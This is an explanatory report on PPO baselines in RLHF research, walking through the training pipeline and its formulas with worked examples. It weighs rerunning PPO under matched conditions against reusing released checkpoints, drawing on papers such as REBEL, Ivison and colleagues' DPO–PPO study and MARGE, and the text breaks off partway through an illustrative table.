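# PPO baselines in RLHF research: reusing trained checkpoints or rerunning the reinforcement learning

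## What a PPO baseline is and how it is produced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score any response with a single number, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The best-known early RLHF systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for that last step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and a paper that proposes one usually compares it with a PPO-trained model, called the PPO baseline. When a paper reports better results than the baseline, readers need to know which PPO model it used and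 who trained that model.

PPO baselines in a single table can differ in how much of the training pipeline the researchers reran. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a training method of the same name, compares that method with PPO on TL;DR, a task in which the model summarises Reddit posts. The win rate is the share of posts for which a judge prefers the model's summary to a human-written one. PPO scored 51.7% against REBEL's 55.1% with models of 1.4 billion parameters, 67.4% against 70.2% at 2.8 billion, and 77.6% against 78.1% at 6.9 billion. The researchers trained the two smaller PPO models themselves, following code that Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) had published in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. At the largest size they trained no PPO model and took the score from Huang and colleagues' paper. In a separate chat experiment, they compared REBEL with APA, another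 reinforcement-learning method, by downloading and scoring Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a model that others had already trained with APA.

### The pipeline and what each stage leaves behind

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The original work on TL;DR, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used OpenAI's own GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues rebuilt that work outside OpenAI using the openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

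The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model on demonstrations, in this case posts with the summaries their writers gave them. Huang and colleagues made one pass over 116,722 examples. The reward model is initialized from one copy of the resulting SFT model, PPO starts from another, and a third is frozen as the reference that PPO must stay close to.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from several models, showed them to labellers in pairs and recorded which summary the labellers preferred. They released 64,832 of these comparisons for the TL;DR dataset, so later teams could train reward models without hiring labellers.

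The reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is a copy of the SFT model with one new layer that outputs a number, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose, and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into the predicted chance that the labeller prefers $y_c$. If the two responses score the same, that chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

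The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. Scores from two reward models still have no common scale, so a PPO model's reward means little unless one knows which reward model gave it.

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model under training, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, and PPO adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward is the score minus a charge:

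$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy with current weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the frozen SFT model gives it with probability $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, at which a log ratio of 20 lowers a response's reward by one point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more likely to be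 right. A policy that moves too far from the SFT model can score higher while the real quality of its responses falls, which is called overoptimization.

PPO needs one more network. The reward model scores only finished responses, but PPO updates the policy token by token, so a value model, or critic, predicts at every token the reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate weights from the policy and started it from the reward model, and Huang and colleagues also started theirs there. The difference between what the policy earned and what the value model predicted is the advantage, which both PPO recipes estimate as

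$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

$s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written before token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction for it. Both $V$ and $\hat{A}$ are zero after the end of the response, so the calculation runs backwards from the last token. $R_t$ is the KL penalty for token $t$, with the reward model's score added at the last token. These systems use a discount factor of 1, which counts later rewards in full, so the formula omits it. The parameter $\lambda$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how much the estimate relies on observed rewards versus the value model's predictions.

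PPO then maximises the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ averages over the tokens in a batch, and $y_t$ is the token generated at position $t$. $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the token has become since then. The clip function replaces any ratio outside $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer limit, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Clipping therefore discourages large changes to the policy within one round of updates, whereas the KL penalty compares the policy with the same SFT model throughout the run.

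### One token, with numbers

Suppose the policy generated a token with probability 0.10, and the token's advantage is +2. Before any update, the ratio is 1 and the token contributes 2.0 to the objective. An update that raises its probability to 0.11 makes the ratio 1.1 and the contribution 2.2, and a further increase would still raise the objective. At 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 and the unclipped term is 2.6, but the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. Raising the probability again would leave the contribution at 2.4, so the token no longer adds to the gradient.

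Taking the minimum matters when an update moves a token's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the same token has an advantage of −2, and updates made for other tokens have raised its probability to 0.13. The unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still changes with the probability, so PPO can lower the probability again. If the probability had fallen to 0.07 instead, the unclipped term would be −1.4 and the clipped term −1.6. The minimum would then be the clipped term, which is constant, so it would not push the probability any lower.

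When PPO clips a token, that token stops contributing to the policy gradient, but its probability can still change because updates from other tokens change the same weights. *REBEL* objects that PPO's clipping cannot guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one.

Huang and colleagues had the policy generate 512 responses per round, trained on each batch four times, and stopped after a million responses, or about 1,950 rounds. During the first pass every probability ratio equals 1, so clipping can take effect only from the second pass on. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course that clipping would never take effect with a single pass over an undivided batch.

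How much the clip contributes depends on the setting. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average in its RLHF runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. The paper attributes this to starting from an SFT model, which is already competent and changes slowly, whereas a robot controller starts from random weights. Two models called PPO may therefore differ in clipping, the component that defines the algorithm, without much effect on the result, while other settings can matter much more.

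A finished PPO run produces a policy, a trained value model, logs of reward and KL over training, and any intermediate checkpoints (saved weights) the team kept. Few releases include all of these. Huang and colleagues list an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO policy for each combination of three model sizes and four seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Their release has 36 checkpoints, each with its training log, but no value models. Anyone can download and score the policies, but continuing PPO training from one would require a new value model.

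### The usual rivals

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses during training. Its loss is the reward-model loss given above, with the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by $\beta \log [\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)]$.

Critic-free methods still sample responses from the policy but drop the value model. They sample several responses to each prompt and compute each one's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three responses get rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the best one has an advantage of 4.5 under RLOO and about 1.4 under GRPO.

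Reinforcement-learning texts, including *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), use "baseline" for the average that RLOO subtracts to reduce the variance of the updates. In this report, the word always means the model used for comparison.

Published comparisons of PPO with these rivals reach different results. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, report that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. Ahmadian and colleagues report that plain REINFORCE, the older algorithm on which RLOO builds, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO. Both findings could be right, because they concern different rivals. But each team trained its own PPO model, so neither result applies directly to the PPO model in the other paper.

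### Three activities that share the name "reproduction"

The option that takes the least work is to download a trained policy, have it answer the test prompts, and pass the answers to a judge. Huang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter summariser, which their own 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed. Rescoring can check a claim about one model, such as its win rate under a given judge, and can expose a mistake in the original evaluation. It cannot show whether the training recipe would produce as good a model again, or whether the released weights came from the luckiest of several runs.

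Rerunning the same code with the original settings and seed checks that the release is complete and reproduces the paper's results, although hardware can still introduce small differences. Reruns with new seeds show how much of the score was due to chance. Every rerun repeats any errors in the code, so a matching score doesn't prove that the code implements the method described in the paper.

In practice, a "rerun" is often looser than that. *REBEL* followed Huang and colleagues' PPO code at the two smaller sizes, but trained low-rank adapters (small added matrices) instead of all the weights. It also lists one training epoch, while the original went through its prompts about 8.6 times. At 2.8 billion parameters, *REBEL* used SFT and reward models downloaded from Huang and colleagues, so only the reinforcement-learning stage was new. The PPO scores provide a fair test of REBEL under those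 conditions, but not a check on Huang and colleagues' figures.

Researchers may also train their own baseline without a published PPO result to work from. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained PPO with a modified copy of TRL, a public RLHF library. It started from the library's default settings and then compared PPO with its own method at several strengths of the KL penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also varied the penalty strength, $\beta$, for PPO, which raised PPO's score but not to the level of the paper's own method. Beating PPO across a range of penalty strengths supports a stronger claim than beating it only at the library defaults.

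Reimplementing a method from its description tests whether the result holds with different code. Huang and colleagues built their pipeline from scratch, with different pretrained models and a single learning rate in place of OpenAI's separate searches, and again found that win rates rose with model size. They could consult some of OpenAI's code, so they did not rely on the description alone. A successful reimplementation like this supports a general claim about the method, but it cannot confirm a particular score because the models and the judge have changed. A failed one is harder to interpret because the method may be weak, the new code may contain a bug, or the paper may have left out a step, which is a common obstacle to reproducing published results.

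Copying a score from another paper, as *REBEL* did for PPO at 6.9 billion parameters, requires none of this work, but the score still reflects the original evaluation. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge summaries of posts from the validation set, while REBEL's score of 78.1% comes from GPT-4 judging summaries of 600 posts from the test set. At the smaller sizes, where GPT-4 judged both methods, REBEL led by 3.4 and 2.8 points, a little over twice the standard deviation between seeds. At the largest size, its lead of half a point is too small to rank the two methods, because REBEL's standard deviation is 1.74 points and the copied PPO score is listed without one.

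## The case for rerunning PPO under matched conditions

"Our method beats PPO" is a claim about two algorithms, so testing it requires two models that differ only in the algorithm that trained them. Both must start from the same pretrained and SFT models and learn from the same preference data, through the same reward model if both methods use one. The prompts, response length limit and compute must also match. Researchers who download a PPO checkpoint instead have to accept its makers' choices for all of these.

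Suppose a team invents an online training method and compares it with a PPO model that another group released two years earlier. The two models might differ as follows (the entries are invented):

| Condition | New method | Released PPO checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 8 billion parameters, from 2025 | 7 billion parameters, from 2023 |
| SFT data | 300,000 demonstrations | 50,000 demonstrations |
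| Preference data | 60,000 pairs, labelled by a language model | 160,000 pairs, labelled by people |
| Reward model | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Training prompts | chat, maths and code | chat |
| Response limit | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Training compute | 600 GPU-hours | 200 GPU-hours |

If the new method wins, any row could be the reason. Write $S(a,c)$ for the score that algorithm $a$ reaches under conditions $c$, with $c_1$ for the new method's conditions and $c_0$ for the checkpoint's. The new method's lead is then a sum of two parts:

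$$S(A,c_1)-S(\mathrm{PPO},c_0)=\underbrace{\big[S(A,c_1)-S(\mathrm{PPO},c_1)\big]}_{\text{algorithm}}+\underbrace{\big[S(\mathrm{PPO},c_1)-S(\mathrm{PPO},c_0)\big]}_{\text{conditions}}.$$

A team with only the checkpoint knows the total but can't separate its two parts without $S(\mathrm{PPO},c_1)$, the score of a PPO model trained under the new method's conditions. To get that score, the team has to run PPO.

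### A matched study of PPO and DPO

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms under matched conditions. Both started from the SFT version of TÜLU 2 13B, an openly released model built on Llama 2. The team used five preference datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. On each dataset, they trained one model with DPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and took the training prompts from the same dataset. They scored every model on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the scores across the six categories.

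| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. Applying that test to the five averages above gives a $t$ of about 3.0, just above the threshold of 2.78.

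The results behind the average are also uneven. PPO scored higher than DPO in coding on every dataset, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Their safety scores were within a point of each other on the other four datasets. PPO scored lower than DPO in truthfulness, by 2.5 points on average and by 8 points on Nectar.

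The same scores show how an unmatched comparison can favor the weaker algorithm. If a team had compared a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback with a released PPO model trained on HH-RLHF, DPO would have won by 61.0 to 57.9, even though PPO did better than DPO on both datasets. In the equation above, that 3.1-point lead is −1.2 points from the algorithm plus 4.3 from the data.

A newer pretrained model can have the same effect. Ivison and colleagues' DPO model built on Llama 3 8B scored 64.1, above their best PPO model built on Llama 2 13B, at 62.8. When they ran PPO on Llama 3 with a reward model of the same size, it scored 64.9. (A sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better performer on Llama 3, but the scores it reports for the main recipe point the other way.)

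Ivison and colleagues rank the preference data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their Llama 2 results give a rough size for each effect. The SFT model scored 56.8, and DPO training on UltraFeedback raised that by 4.2 points. Switching to PPO added 1.2, and replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one added 0.6. Adding more maths and coding prompts then lowered the score by 0.4.

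The 4.2 points are the difference between DPO on the best dataset and no preference training, so they somewhat overstate the role of data. But the choice of dataset still matters a great deal with the same algorithm. DPO's scores in the table above span 6.3 points, about nine times PPO's average lead.

Reward models and prompts mattered more for maths than for the overall average. With UltraFeedback prompts, the larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 53% to 58%. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best model reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

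Researchers can't match reward models by choosing two with similar benchmark scores. Ivison and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a larger mixture of datasets. The two scored 73.6 and 73.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The PPO model trained with the first did better on GSM8K, a math benchmark (58.0% vs. 51.5%), but had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark (26.7% vs. 31.6%). A matched comparison therefore needs the same reward model on both sides.

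The study matched the amount of labelled data but not the compute. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO uses far more compute than DPO and that they did not measure the difference. Their result therefore applies to someone with a fixed set of preference pairs, and someone with a fixed number of GPU-hours might reach a different conclusion.

### When the conditions change the winner

The differences in conditions described so far give one algorithm an advantage that a rerun can remove. Conditions can also change which algorithm is better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model. It measures a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, and begins with the ideal case of unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

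If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and finds the best policy available. DPO fits the policy directly to the preferences, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this produces a worse policy. If the policy model can represent the ideal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF optimises a faulty score, while DPO recovers the ideal policy because it doesn't use a separate reward model. When both models are too limited, either method can produce the better policy.

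Shi and colleagues use this result to explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper. They consider that paper's reward model weak because it started from GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, and was trained for only three epochs. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with a stronger reward model.

The amount of preference data matters too. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and compared how well each recovered the preferences. As the data shrank, the reward models did better than the DPO models. They argue this is because a reward model only has to learn which finished responses are good, while DPO has to build that information into the probability of every token.

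If the ranking can change in this way, one matched comparison shows which method is better under only one set of conditions. A general claim that a method beats PPO needs several matched comparisons, ideally including some with a strong reward model and some with a weak one.

### Who tunes the baseline

The main objection to reruns is that the person who reruns PPO is usually the person whose new method has to beat it. They may have spent months adjusting that method, and then run PPO with a library's default settings. They look for a bug if their own method scores badly, but they have less reason to look if PPO does, because that is the result they hoped for. This can happen without any dishonesty, and it can matter a lot, since Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depend heavily on a few training settings.

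Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across reasonable settings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 16 settings should then score about 1.8 points above average. A team that tries 16 settings for its own method and one for PPO should therefore expect to "beat" PPO by about 1.8 points, more than twice the average gap that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO.

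Ivison and colleagues' Llama 3 runs show how misleading a single PPO run can be. PPO scored 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model and UltraFeedback prompts, while DPO scored 64.1. With a prompt mix that had lowered PPO's score by only 0.4 points on Llama 2, PPO scored 58.9, because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. A team that had run PPO only with the mixed prompts would have reported that DPO wins by about five points. Ivison and colleagues had no new algorithm to defend, searched over settings for both methods in pilot experiments, and published all of these runs.

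Papers that do introduce a new method often include useful information about how they handled PPO. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) propose a method that keeps collecting preference labels during training and uses them to update the reward model. Before testing it, they compared existing methods on four synthetic tasks where they could compute the true reward. PPO clearly beat DPO at using many different nouns (24.9 against 12) and at working through arithmetic (−13.2 against −17.1, where zero is perfect). It lost narrowly at including words from a list (6.7 against 6.9), and it also lost at producing text to which a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does (−0.20 against 0.08). An online version of DPO, trained with a reward model as PPO was, beat both on every task.

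Singhal and colleagues write that they chose the settings that worked best, and that the KL coefficient and batch size mattered most for stable training. Their appendix gives a full search over settings for a different baseline, a version of online DPO that uses only true preference labels, but not for PPO. On the word-list task, that baseline's reward was 12.1 with one pass over each batch, 16.2 with four and 2.1 with sixteen.

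PPO beat DPO by a wide margin on two tasks, so the PPO code worked. The 0.2-point loss on the word-list task is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because changing one setting moved another baseline's score by 14 points on that task, and there is no similar range for PPO.

In *MARGE*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that PPO failed to converge with the sampling settings they used to train their own method, which has a model solve maths problems by continuing from points partway through its own earlier solutions. Those settings were a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely ones. For PPO, they set both values to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They don't explain the failure. One possibility is that PPO's update assumes responses drawn from the full distribution, and top-p sampling cuts part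 of it off.

This disclosure helps PPO's case because it shows that the team looked for settings that worked. It also shows that "matched conditions" can't mean that every setting is identical. The data, models and prompts should be the same, but each algorithm needs its own learning rate and sampling settings. Otherwise, the comparison may only show which algorithm better suits the shared settings.

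MARGE and its PPO baseline differ in more than the algorithm. They used different software libraries, and PPO had half MARGE's learning rate and batch size. On the MATH benchmark, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the starting model, MARGE scored 61.1% and PPO 58.7%. Gao and colleagues also trained a GRPO baseline with MARGE's library and settings, and it scored 59.9%. MARGE's 1.2-point lead over GRPO is therefore better evidence for its way of exploring solutions than its 2.4-point lead over PPO.

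Gao and colleagues also checked the effect of compute. MARGE normally needs about 3.3 times as much generation and training as ordinary sampling on this model. When they reduced this so that training times were roughly equal, MARGE's lead over PPO on MATH shrank from 2.4 points to 2.0. On GSM8K, it went from 0.2 points ahead of PPO to 0.4 behind. The paper reports both comparisons, so readers can judge which one matters to them.

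Shi and colleagues avoided the difficulty by leaving PPO out. To test their theory they trained GPT-2-large models with three seeds, but for the RLHF side they replaced PPO with a regression loss, which they found more stable:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big]^2.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the scaled log ratio from DPO's loss. For two responses sampled from the policy, the loss is the squared difference between the gap in their scores and the gap in their scaled log ratios. If the first response's score is 2 points higher and its scaled log ratio is 0.5 higher, the loss is $(2-0.5)^2 = 2.25$, and training raises the first response's probability relative to the second's. The method uses no clipping or value model. For freshly sampled responses, the average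 gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the usual RLHF objective, so the loss is a reasonable substitute in a test of the theory.

Shi and colleagues' results matched the theory. RLHF did better when the reward model was perfect and the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when the reward model was the weak part. But "RLHF" in their plots does not mean PPO, so these experiments can't show how PPO compares with DPO. They also state that they did not tune their settings extensively, so the size of the gaps deserves less weight than the direction.

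### Equal search budgets, declared in advance

A team can answer the objection about incentives by giving PPO and the new method the same search budget and publishing that budget in a plan before training begins. The plan would state how many settings the team will try for each method, which ranges it will search and which validation score it will use to pick the winner. The team would then score each method's winner once on test prompts not used in the search. In the earlier example, trying 16 settings for each method gives both the same expected gain of 1.8 points, so the gain cancels out.

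The advance declaration matters because a search has no natural end. A team can try a few more settings if its method is trailing and stop if it is leading. Both decisions look reasonable at the time, and readers of the paper can't detect them.

An equal tuning budget can be measured in trials or in GPU-hours. Giving both methods the same number of trials means the slower one uses more compute, while giving them the same GPU-hours means it runs fewer trials. PPO also has settings that DPO lacks, such as the clipping range and the value model's learning rate, so 16 trials explore its settings less thoroughly. And researchers have usually tuned a new method informally for months before the search they report. Starting PPO's search from the best published recipe offsets some of that advantage.

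Extra trials can't fix a bug in the PPO code, because every trial would contain it. A PPO run that leaves the model worse than it started is one warning sign of such a bug. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with MetaMath-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, accuracy on MATH fell from 28.7% before training to 27.8% after PPO, while REINFORCE++, trained with the same library, raised it to 30.3%. The drop could reflect a real weakness of PPO on this model, a poor choice of settings or an error in the code, and a larger search budget would rule out only the poor settings.

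## The case for comparing against released checkpoints

A team that downloads its PPO baseline can't weaken it by trying too few training settings or overlooking a bug in the training code. Someone else trained it, usually before the new method existed, and had a reason to want PPO to work, such as a paper about PPO or a library that offers it. The team can still pick a poor checkpoint, but anyone can download the same file and test it.

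Fixed weights also give every team the same baseline. Suppose two papers report leads over PPO of 3 and 6 points, each measured against a different PPO model. The larger lead may reflect a better method or a weaker PPO model. If both papers use the same downloaded weights, test prompts and judge, the quality of the PPO model doesn't affect the difference between the two leads.

Researchers can also use saved weights to run tests that nobody had planned during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, compared DPO and PPO summarisers on TL;DR and then tested the same models on news articles without retraining them. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

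With released weights, a later team can score every model again under a new judge. It has to generate and judge the responses, but it doesn't have to rerun PPO training. Published scores alone don't allow this. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, used one particular version of GPT-4 as their judge, and once a judge goes out of service, nobody can add a new method to the old results.

### Reusing earlier computation

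In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should build on networks and data from earlier projects instead of routinely training agents from scratch. Their evidence comes from games and control tasks, not RLHF.

One argument for reusing checkpoints is that rerunning the training can be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replicating AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft at grandmaster level, would cost several million dollars. Even the standard benchmark of more than 50 Atari games takes over 1,000 GPU-days with five runs per game. Most researchers can't afford this, so they work on small problems and risk drawing conclusions that don't hold for large ones.

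One experiment continued training DQN, an early Atari-playing agent, after its first 200 million frames, using a newer optimiser and a lower learning rate. After 20 million more frames, the agent matched a DQN agent trained from scratch for 400 million frames with the newer optimiser. The extra training took a few hours on one GPU, rather than the week needed to train from scratch. This saves time only if someone has already trained the agent for the first 200 million frames, as is the case for anyone who downloads a checkpoint.

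Perciatelli, an agent that steers stratospheric balloons, trained for 40 days on a large distributed system. Agarwal and colleagues trained new agents from scratch for 10 to 12 hours each, and none matched it. The new agent with Perciatelli's algorithm and network design did particularly badly. Perciatelli had also trained on a wider geographical region, so the gap isn't due to training time alone. But a paper that used this new agent as its baseline would have made the algorithm look much weaker than it is, and rerunning PPO on a small compute budget can misrepresent PPO in the same way.

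Agarwal and colleagues mostly use old agents as starting points, though, whereas a PPO baseline is a finished model that new methods are compared against. For a fair comparison, they require every method to build on exactly the same earlier work, and they ask researchers to release checkpoints and data so that others can do this. They also compared two starting agents with similar scores. New agents got different results depending on which one they learned from, but the ranking of three learning methods stayed the same. That is encouraging, although the test covered only those two agents on Atari games.

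DrQ, an algorithm designed to learn from little data, beat another algorithm, Rainbow, when both trained briefly from scratch, but Rainbow won when both learned from an existing agent. A ranking of methods that build on a checkpoint may therefore not hold when they train from scratch.

In RLHF, the earlier work consists of the SFT model, the preference data, the reward model and the training prompts. If a team trains its new method from the same ones as a released PPO model, it gets a matched comparison without running PPO. In the notation used earlier, the new method moves to the checkpoint's conditions $c_0$, and its lead becomes

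$$S(A,c_0)-S(\mathrm{PPO},c_0).$$

Evaluating the new method and the released PPO checkpoint under the same conditions removes the part of the new method's lead that came from evaluating them differently. Only the new method has to be trained, since the checkpoint can be downloaded and evaluated.

This is the best answer to the demand for reruns, but it has drawbacks. The team has to test its method on the checkpoint's older pretrained model, and a method that wins there may not win on a newer one, because which algorithm is better can depend on the conditions. The team also may not know how many settings the checkpoint's makers tried, so it can't easily give its own method the same amount of tuning. The makers also have to release more than the final policy.

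### What teams have released

OpenAI published its 1.3-billion-parameter TL;DR summariser with code for running it. The instructions in *summarize-from-feedback* include one command for sampling summaries from the PPO policy and another for scoring them with a released reward model, so an outsider can see both the policy's summaries and how the reward model scores them.

The next group of models came from trlX, CarperAI's RLHF library. Users could download an SFT model for TL;DR, a reward model and PPO-trained models, often as separate uploads. CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_rm_checkpoint* consists of a single 11.8-gigabyte weights file with no README, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn how CarperAI trained that reward model.

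Huang and colleagues' 36 checkpoints, described earlier, cover the same task. CleanRL, an open-source reinforcement-learning project, hosts SFT and reward models for TL;DR at the same three sizes. *REBEL* reused some of these models, which gave its PPO baseline and its own method a shared starting point of the kind Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

The fullest of these PPO releases is the *tulu v25 suite*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with Ivison and colleagues' study. It contains PPO and DPO policies, reward models, value models, preference datasets and the prompts used in PPO training. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* describes a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, and the suite includes PPO models trained with the same dataset. A team with a third method could start from TÜLU 2 13B, train on that data and compare its model with both.

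Developers rarely release value models, because a chatbot doesn't need one to answer questions. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 13B RM* suggests using them as a starting point for further research and to improve the PPO models' responses. A program can improve the responses by using the value model's predictions to choose between possible continuations.

More recent projects publish much of their training material, but often for a different kind of reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists separate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from a member of the Olmo team, says the models come with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. InfoQ (2025) reports that Ai2 published so much because the final model alone lacks the context people need to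 modify it. But Olmo 3's last stage uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking whether an answer is correct. Its checkpoints are useful for studying that kind of training, but they don't provide a PPO baseline for learning from human preferences.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes scoring an AI agent's progress by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with the reference model used in its training. The method needs both models, but the paper says many companies still release only the final one. It uses five model families, citing the limited number of public pairs. For two of them, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B, it pairs the final model with the published base model.

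Some teams also use reward models that others trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model after pretraining, uses the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in its RLHF stage. It takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF and uses the reward model to score the policy's own responses. A team comparing another algorithm with the one in *Rufus-Air* could use the same reward model.

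### What the extra files allow

Testing a final policy can't show whether its developers stopped training at the right time. In the trlX summarisation run described in Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, the developers chose the final model by its average reward on the development set, whose posts they had also used as PPO training prompts. They therefore favoured the policy that scored highest on its own training prompts, under the same reward model used to train it. If the policy had begun to overoptimise, this rule could have picked a worse model.

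Intermediate checkpoints let other people apply a different rule. Suppose a PPO run left four of them, with the following results (the numbers are invented):

| PPO training step | Average reward | KL from SFT model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 5 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 61% |
| 1,500 | 2.5 | 20 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 35 | 46% |

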